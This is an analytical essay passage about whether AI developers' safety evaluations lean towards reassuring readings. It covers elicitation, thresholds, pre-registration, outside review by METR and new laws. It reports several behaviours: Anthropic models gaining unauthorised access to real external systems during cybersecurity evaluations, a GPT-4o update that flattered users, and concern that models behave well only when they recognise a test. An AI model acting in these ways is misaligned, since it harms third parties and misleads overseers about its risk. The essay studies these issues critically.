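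The re-run also exposed an error in the other direction. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs would crash on almost any unexpected character, which made the tests much easier than Meta had intended. After they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55. They wanted to show that models could do better than Meta had found, but they looked for faults in a result that suited them.

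Meta's low score for GPT-4 Turbo is poor evidence that a developer was lenient toward its own product, since the model belonged to a competitor. Bhatt and colleagues used each model's default settings, avoided tying the tests to particular tools, and expected models to improve. This was a fair way to compare many models, but it could not show what an attacker with good tools would achieve.

Their practical conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand also thought that AI needed substantial progress before it would make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. So in 2024 a test could understate a model's score by 95 points out of 100 without hiding an immediate danger, but the same method would also have failed to detect a model that was dangerous.

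### One attempt or several

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives two more examples of scores that rose on a second measurement. Stein-Perlman runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims.

On some tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. The difference of 0.30 is ten times the improvement Anthropic reported for its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.24. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker and accepts that there might be a good reason for this, but thinks the company should have given it.

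In the other example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, and got about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce a jump of this size, since a model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Scores on research tasks are especially sensitive to the number of attempts, because most of an AI agent's attempts barely improve on the starting code, while an occasional one does extremely well.

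Both of DeepMind's scores are valid. One estimates how well a single attempt goes, and the other how well the best of several goes. Which score matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Attackers can run an exploit to see if it works, so nine failures in ten attempts do little to hinder them. A novice with ten protocols for growing a virus, nine of them flawed, may be unable to tell which one to follow.

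Anthropic's approach to repeated attempts has changed more than once. According to Stein-Perlman, it originally planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing one attempt on AI research tasks. In its February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic usually reported the best of 30 runs.

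Developers have long since replaced all the models with these scores, but tools still make a large difference, as they did to Opus 4.6's speedup of low-level code. But RE-Bench has little room left for such gains. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks, compared with 0.62 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

Even METR, whose elicitation had more than doubled Anthropic's score, has run short of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. Without harder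 tests, an outside evaluator has to rely on judgment, much as a developer does.

### High scores that did not count as danger

Stein-Perlman's more basic complaint is that developers publish high scores without explaining why they indicate safety. OpenAI ran four biology tests on its model o3 in spring 2025. The model came close to the maximum on the first, and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its "High" threshold. It didn't explain how it knew that o3 was still below that threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

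OpenAI's conclusion may still have been correct, since the laboratory trial described in CSIS's primer later found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. The trial could have missed a modest effect, and OpenAI did not have the results when it judged o3. Still, critics who read expert-level scores as proof of danger can also be wrong.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in other reports. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological abilities because the model did not consistently get people through the hardest stages. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber abilities partly because its models could not solve enough professional-level hacking challenges, although its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman accepted, however, that DeepMind's cyber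 scores were low enough to suggest safety.

Anthropic published more of its criteria. Its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described these biology tests, among others.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model | Acceptable risk if the model multiplies scores by 2.8 or less; significant extra risk at 5 or more | 2.1 |
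| Multi-step virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the threshold; above 80% indicates that the model has reached it | 69.7% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat experts on 17 |
| LabBench, a test of laboratory knowledge | Human level or better on all four parts | "Saturated" |

Two of these criteria were very hard to meet. In the planning trial, two groups without the model averaged 24% and 27%. A perfect score would have been only about four times as high, so no model could have reached a factor of five. The lower figure of 2.8 was possible, since it corresponded to average scores of 67% and 76%. Participants who used the model averaged 50% and 57%. On the weapons questions, a typical expert would presumably beat the expert baseline about half the time, and the model did so on 17 of 33. Stein-Perlman calls Anthropic's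 thresholds for these two kinds of test absurd.

Anthropic had reasons for concluding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. It had decided before the trial that an average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate danger. No participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures, and outside experts found that the model still made mistakes that would have prevented real-world success. But the company saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and three months later it applied them to Claude Opus 4.

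Anthropic's use of LabBench is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in February that it no longer considered the test "a valid rule-out evaluation". According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's May report on the Claude 4 models did not mention this and said only that they were below the threshold. Anthropic gave no explanation. The models may have done very well overall but missed human level on one of the test's four parts, which would leave them technically below the threshold. But if the test was too easy to rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it could not rule them out in a stronger model either. No later evidence has shown that Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stronger safeguards, was dangerous.

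### Trusting the better news

Developers sometimes have to choose between test scores and people's impressions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later reported that its automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its release checks included no specific test for such sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

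With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic did the reverse, relying on staff impressions when most of its automated tests no longer supported a rule-out. Each company gave more weight to the more reassuring kind of evidence, and each had a respectable reason, since a few testers' unease is vague and a test that a model has outgrown provides little information. Two cases from different companies cannot establish a habit, but a developer that felt free to choose either kind of evidence after seeing both would have the flexibility that Simmons and colleagues warned about.

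In 2026, Anthropic faced the more serious finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

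The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, and their instructions gave them some reason to think that the targets were fake. Neither fact shows what the models would have done if they had known the targets were real. The evidence justified treating the incidents as ambiguous, but the letter presented them as reassuring.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers have also acted as if a model were dangerous when they could not show that it was. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

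Both companies kept their estimates uncertain and made cautious decisions. Under MacCoun's formula, caution is the better choice when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. Neither company claimed that its model was dangerous, so these decisions are not signed errors in the pessimistic direction. They are still evidence against the suspicion that developers always resolve doubt in their own favour. The evaluation results also apparently had a considerable effect on the companies' safeguards or release decisions, although Stein-Perlman did not expect such results to have much effect.

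Anthropic did not fully carry out its decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters that were supposed to stop models from helping to build biological weapons. A developer can therefore classify a model cautiously and still protect people less than the classification implies.

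The best-known case of caution is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that powerful models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that attackers might have the advantage at first. The limited release was meant to let defenders start fixing their software before similar models became widely available.

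Some people suspect that developers exaggerate such dangers because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful. This attracts attention from customers and investors, and may encourage governments to write rules that established companies can meet more easily than new ones. Amodei has acknowledged that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's precautions, but argues that the precautions were commercially costly. Mowshowitz agrees that they cost Anthropic a lot and rejects the idea of a nefarious scheme, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act.

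If a developer gives something up to take a precaution, that is some evidence that it sincerely believes its own warning, but it cannot show that the warning was accurate. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a general release of Mythos Preview would have caused serious harm, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners.

Developers sometimes keep models private for reasons other than caution, so counting every unreleased model as an example of caution would give them too much credit. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may consider the model too dangerous, may have specialised it for internal work, or may not want to help its competitors.

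### Anthropic raises its own ratings

In August 2026, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, as ai.rud.is points out, although neither went above "low". It raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap in its filters.

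Anthropic rated misalignment risk more cautiously than its own argument required. According to Mowshowitz, the company's individual claims implied that the risk was very low, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Showing both the estimate and the uncertainty lets readers who disagree work out what each contributed. Mowshowitz agreed with the final rating but found several of the supporting arguments weak, and he complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded an objection without changing its conclusion.

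The new ratings also imply that the old ones were too favourable. The filters had already been failing for about nine months when Anthropic published its February ratings. One of the four intrusions, by an early version of Opus 4.6, took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Because Anthropic did not know these facts in February, they are no evidence that it read the February evidence unfairly. They do show that an optimistic error can arise before anyone interprets the evidence, because nobody has looked for problems.

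This episode could be counted as either cautious or optimistic, because Anthropic's decision to raise the ratings was cautious but the earlier ratings were optimistic by the company's own later standard.

### Agreement for different reasons

METR published its review of the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

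The reason a model is judged safe determines how long that conclusion will last. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, a more capable successor may not be. Safety may carry over to the next model if it comes from developers knowing how to give a model good aims and being able to verify that they have succeeded. A reader who saw only that Anthropic and METR agreed on "low" would miss this difference.

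However, the difference is one of emphasis, because Anthropic's argument also depended partly on limited ability. The company claimed that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. But they found that some examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. As with the statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of research, the public version gave the more favourable impression.

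METR had agreed with Anthropic on similar grounds before. In a 2025 review, METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, citing both experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. It still thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March, its main objection was that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the results. In May, METR (2026) again accepted a conclusion about Opus 4.6 that it considered badly supported.

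This record mildly supports Anthropic's conclusions but reduces confidence in its arguments. The evidence is limited because METR cannot independently observe the true risk, so METR and Anthropic might share a mistake, particularly if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

### Why the tally is not a rate

The table brings the main cases together. "Optimistic" describes the first reading, not the company's motive.

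| Case | First reading | Later evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflow tests, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 | 1.00 with tools and ten attempts | Score optimistic; practical conclusion probably right |
| Anthropic's research tasks, 2025 | 0.21 | METR had measured 0.51 | Score probably optimistic |
| Google DeepMind's research test, 2025 | About 0.15 | About 0.72 with several attempts | Optimistic if users can retry |
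| OpenAI's o3 in biology, 2025 | "On the cusp" of the threshold | No significant benefit from mid-2025 models in a laboratory trial | Possibly right |
| LabBench, 2025 | Claude 4 models below the threshold | None | Unknown; reasoning inconsistent |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fit for release | OpenAI withdrew it | Optimistic |
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Danger not ruled out | No proof either way | Cautious decision |
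| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Too risky for general release | No general release to test the warning | Cautious decision; accuracy unknown |
| Anthropic's intrusions, 2026 | Result of a misconfiguration | Anthropic retreated from its letter | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic's February ratings, 2026 | Misalignment risk "very low" | Anthropic raised it to "low" | Optimistic by its later standard |
| Anthropic's August misalignment rating, 2026 | "Low" | METR agreed, for different reasons | Probably right; argument too weak |

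Several of the first readings were too optimistic, and none was clearly too pessimistic. These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that developers almost always err towards "safe".

Critics tend to look for false reassurance. Stein-Perlman, who drew attention to the first five cases, described the examples of poor elicitation as "cherry-picked", since there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. Re-runs add another bias. Researchers usually repeat a test with better tools because they think the score was too low, and better tools rarely make a model do worse, so almost every such comparison will produce an optimistic signed error. It is fairer to judge the developer on whether it allowed enough room for improvement when it interpreted the first score.

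As in accident investigations, excessive caution is harder to expose than false reassurance. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent without extra safeguards and nothing had happened, people might have concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI did apply them, so the absence of a disaster could equally mean that the model was harmless or that the safeguards worked.

Suppose developers make 20 wrong judgments, ten too optimistic and ten too pessimistic. If half of the optimistic errors are discovered but only one of the pessimistic ones is, the public record will contain five optimistic errors and one pessimistic error. Optimistic errors will appear to make up 83% of the total, when the true figure is 50%.

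Companies' choices about disclosure could distort the record in the opposite direction, because companies have more reason to publicise their precautions than to reveal that they dismissed a test result in a way that would embarrass them. In 2025, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not release the results, and Amazon said it had done a little testing of its Nova models but released no results either. Anthropic keeps some of its biological thresholds and results private because it considers them sensitive, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. Some of this secrecy is justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking the companies' judgments. It is unclear whether selective disclosure hides more optimistic errors than critics' attention adds to the record.

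The cases are also too closely related to count as 11 separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic appears in more than half of them, partly because it publishes so much. Six date from 2025, when developers were using similar methods on models of similar strength. A company that published nothing would not appear in the table, however badly it interpreted its tests.

A systematic search avoids some of these problems. After discovering the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Claude may have missed some, and Anthropic was still using one of its own models to examine its models. But the company searched a defined set of records whether or not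 it already suspected a problem, so the number of incidents can be compared with the number of transcripts searched, which isn't possible with a collection of famous cases.

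## Procedures that could correct the lean in AI evaluation

Anthropic's transcript search covered a defined set of records, whether or not the company suspected a problem in them. A developer can similarly decide which tests to run and what each result will mean before it sees any scores. Other procedures apply when staff write up the results or outsiders review them. Most of them limit only some of the five moves: discounting a bad result, accepting a good one without checking elicitation, re-running a test, changing the threshold, and substituting expert judgment.

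### Pre-registration

Pre-registration mainly limits discounting and re-running, because the developer has to say in advance which results it may throw out and how many times it will run the test. The table shows a possible entry for an evaluation of 100 hacking tasks.

| Item | What the developer records before testing |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model break into ordinary business networks? A true ability to solve 50% of the tasks would count as dangerous. |
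| Assumption | A model that could break into such networks would solve at least half of these tasks. |
| Model | The version intended for release, retrained not to refuse |
| Elicitation budget | Ten attempts per task, with a command line and a debugger. Two engineers have ten working days to improve the prompts, using separate practice tasks. |
| Forecast | 35%, with an 80% chance of a score between 25% and 45% |
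| Score that triggers action | 42% or more means stronger safeguards before release. |
| Reasons for discarding an attempt | A server failure, a missing file or the wrong model version. The person who decides cannot see whether the attempt succeeded. |
| Checks for faults | Whatever the score, staff read 20 solved tasks for signs of contamination and 20 unsolved ones for refusals, broken tools or deliberate failure. |
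| Retesting | One full repeat, whatever the first score. The average counts, and the developer publishes both scores. |
| Sign-off | The head of evaluations and an outside reviewer sign before testing. The reviewer later compares the plan with the report. Nobody responsible for the release date signs. |

The action score is lower than 50% because a dangerous model can score badly by chance. With 100 independent tasks, the noise is about 5 points, and a score falls more than 1.645 times the noise below the true ability only 5% of the time:

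50 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 42

A model with a true ability of 30% would reach 42% only about once in a hundred tests. With only 25 tasks, the noise would be 10 points, so the developer would have to act at about 34%, a score the same model would reach by chance about a third of the time. A larger test therefore lets a developer be cautious with few false alarms.

This margin allows only for noise. If the engineers think that better tools could add another ten points, the developer should act at about 32%. As Barnett and Thiergart recommend, the entry also states an assumption about what the tasks measure, so that critics can challenge it before the result gives anyone a reason to defend it.

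Published entries of this kind seem to be rare. By spring 2025, OpenAI was setting indicative thresholds and Anthropic was publishing thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how the results would combine into a conclusion. They suggest that, before testing, developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal much more risk than expected. Developers could still revise their interpretation as they learned more. A non-binding plan is still useful because readers can see when the developer has departed from it and ask why.

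Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a fuller protocol in *PREP-Eval* and believe it is the first comprehensive one for AI evaluation. Evaluators set their goals, design the test, and register a plan before running it. They can change the plan later but have to document the changes. Two of the protocol's creators work at the European Commission's AI Office. Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six examples and consider it particularly valuable for small and medium-sized teams, so it is unclear whether a leading developer would follow it when a release was at stake.

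GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* argues that if a developer cannot predict how its model will do on further tests, it probably cannot predict how the model will behave in the real world. Many forecasts like the one in the entry would also show whether a developer's expectations lean in one direction. But a developer that always used weak elicitation could learn to predict its own low scores accurately, so good forecasts would not show that the tests were sound.

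Developers often test a model during training, so they may know roughly what the final score will be when they write the plan. To address this, they would have to register the plan before the first such test or disclose every earlier score. Publishing some details of the plan might help attackers or competitors, but a developer could give those details to an outside body, which could later confirm publicly that the developer had followed its plan. The plan may achieve little unless someone checks it against what the developer did, as the undeclared changes in medical trials show.

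### Commitments and how developers can change them

A pre-registered plan sets out in advance what a result will mean, and an if-then commitment adds what the developer will do about it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, gives the example of pausing the training of more powerful models until safety measures are in place. Such commitments make it harder to move a threshold or turn to expert judgment after a bad result, but only if the developer cannot easily change them.

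The main developers have all left themselves room to relax their safety commitments if competitors do not match them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's May 2025 policy included a similar exception. It also required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

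A competitor's release can be a legitimate reason to change a decision, because withholding a model prevents less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help elsewhere. But the release doesn't make the developer's own model less capable, so the developer should still record that the model crossed the threshold. An exception for competitors' releases also requires the developer to judge how dangerous its rival's model is and how weak the rival's safeguards are, and the developer has an interest in both answers. If every developer relied on such an exception, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

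Mowshowitz wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because commitments are meant for such cases. Developers in a hurry to release a model will tend to find rationalisations. He thinks they should follow rules that now look foolish even when this puts them at some real disadvantage, partly to set an example.

The opposing argument is that some tests turn out to measure nothing useful. OpenAI's protein test revealed the number of correct answers through a variable name, and keeping it would not have made anyone safer. A flawed threshold can also hide danger. Anthropic's old threshold for automated research, for example, did not cover a large acceleration that fell short of full automation.

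A developer can partly satisfy both sides by applying stricter rules immediately and more lenient ones only from the next model onwards. Suppose the threshold is 50, a model scores 53, and the staff then find good reasons to raise the threshold to 55. The developer would treat this model as dangerous and apply the new threshold to its successor. If the staff were right, the company would have used unnecessary safeguards for one model. If it could choose between 50 and 55 after every test, its real threshold would always be 55.

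This rule would not suit broken tests, since it makes no sense to act on a meaningless score. When a test is broken, the developer could treat the question as unanswered, rather than answered in its favour, until it had a better test.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as its numbers. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its threshold for novel biological weapons focuses on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes other ways a model could help. Anthropic listed its threshold changes near the start of its August risk report, where they are easy to find. Reporting how recent models would have fared under both the old and new versions would also help readers.

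### Asking staff neutral questions

Where a developer has to rely on its staff's judgment, it can at least ask them in a way that does not favour one answer. After reviewing Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, METR recommended several changes:

- Offer an answer such as "less than 1%", or let people enter any percentage.
- Use neutral wording, instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule a capability out.
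- Ask more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.

METR rated the small sample as a minor issue, but it limits what even a unanimous result can show. If 16 randomly chosen employees all thought a model was below the threshold, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 17% of the whole staff disagreed (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 5%). To lower that 17% to 5%, it would have to survey 59 people and find no dissent.

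A developer could also measure the effect of its wording by randomly giving half of the staff a form about abilities they expect to see and the other half one about abilities they don't expect to see. A clear difference between the groups' answers would show that the form was influencing them. Follow-up conversations should include everyone, or a random sample chosen before the answers come in.

None of this would make employees good at forecasting. METR was especially sceptical that they could judge how much a model they had seldom used would improve with better elicitation. It therefore also recommended tracking indicators that do not depend on employees' impressions, such as how efficiently the company's methods use computing power and how much the company spends on different inputs to research.

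### Reporting enough to check

Reporting standards help outsiders notice when a developer has misjudged a result, though they don't prevent the misjudgment. STREAM, a checklist researchers published in 2025, applies to benchmark tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria include reporting the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the scores of human experts. The checklist also covers which results would have changed the conclusion, whether the developer recorded them in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

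Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. The Gemini report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, even counting partial credit.

Missing details can change how a result looks. DeepMind compared Gemini's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison was uneven on one test because the experts had taken a harder version. But someone who read only DeepMind's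 report could not have known that the model performed at about expert level.

A model may refuse to do things it is able to do, so developers also need to specify which version of it they tested. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for results for each model both with and without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards scores low only because it refuses, anyone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the model can still use the ability. In early 2025, companies rarely tested both versions. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model without reporting how often the model still refused, and Meta's cyber tests "without guardrails" used models that still refused some requests.

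A complete report can still support a biased conclusion. The STREAM comparison also covers only three reports from 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time. Reporting standards are most useful against weak elicitation, which readers cannot detect from a score alone. They help less with expert judgment, unless the developer publishes what the experts disagreed about.

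### Internal critics and AI reviewers

An internal critic can see evidence that a company will not publish, and can object before the company decides. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was released with an internal review by two named people and an outside review by METR. Naming the internal reviewers gives them a reputation to protect. But they still work for the company and usually know which conclusion would let a release go ahead.

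In the mock lawsuit, people who read the evidence before learning which side they were on reached agreement more often. A developer could imitate this by giving its critics transcripts and scores from several models without identifying the new one. The critics would decide how dangerous each model was before learning which model's release depended on their judgment. Experienced staff might recognise the new model anyway, so the method would work better for judging single transcripts than whole models.

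Critics also need some distance from the people who build the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to separate assessment and development duties to make assessments more objective. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

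This arrangement has advantages, because people who work near the engineers may learn of problems sooner, and a central team's warnings can be ignored. But it could also make evaluators more reluctant to delay their colleagues' work. After the reported change, OpenAI declared that Astra had met its Critical threshold, so the new structure did not prevent a finding of danger in that case.

Anthropic has begun to use AI as a critic. Its August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that a company that knows what its alignment tests measure may end up with models that do well on those tests without being better aligned. But the assessment covered Claude models and was written by the company that trained Claude, so Claude may share those models' faults or have learned to find Anthropic's style of argument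 persuasive.

A developer could test an AI reviewer for bias by planting faults in draft reports. Suppose ten faults make a model look too safe and ten make it look too dangerous. If the reviewer found eight of the faults that exaggerate danger but only four that exaggerate safety, its corrections would push the final reports towards "safe", even though each correction was right. The same test would work on human reviewers if they did not know which reports contained planted faults.

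### Outside review

Outside reviewers can question any of the five moves, but how useful their review is depends on what they can see, what they can publish, and how much they depend on the developer. METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. One was for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

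| Review | Company's control over publication | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report on automated research | Could veto the review or redact sensitive information; did neither | Some private evidence, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations |
| Pilot with four companies | Could not veto the public report; could redact or anonymise its own private information, or withdraw silently | Each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and other private information |
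| Anthropic's August report on misalignment | Could veto or redact; did neither | The internal version of the report |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, published in November | Could redact any private information, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | The private risk report and extensive other data |

A veto can make reviewers cautious even if the company never uses it, and METR said in its review of the February report that it wanted to move away from general vetoes. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. With those disclosures, readers know how much they are taking on trust. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

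Any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing unwelcome findings. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, its report would have the same kind of bias that one-sided checking produces in a developer. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

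Anthropic has since offered evaluators better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can still require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. Having an independent arbitrator settle disputed redactions would remove that conflict of interest without forcing the company to publish its secrets.

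Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but admits to having no proof.

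METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments but accepts free access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money. Staff cannot keep them for themselves as they could a fee, but METR uses them for its research, so losing them would harm that work.

The concern that METR could lose access is harder to dismiss than the concern about its funding. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could still test the company's released models but could no longer examine its internal ones. Even so, METR published the finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, which a reviewer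 anxious to please the company would have had reason to avoid.

One remedy is to make readers less dependent on the reviewer's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and notice if an evaluator was too friendly. The November assessment fell well short of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Using several reviewers would also help. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as well as METR. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so in August.

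### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these practices into rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic abilities. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

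New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Carro and colleagues explain, signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks and draw on independent sources of information when designing them. Signatories also agree to define tiers of risk in advance and to report to the AI Office. The code goes further than the American laws on outside evaluation, because developers are expected to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

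All three let developers write most of their own thresholds, whereas regulators set the aircraft load rule. This makes all three better at exposing changes to thresholds than at preventing lenient thresholds.

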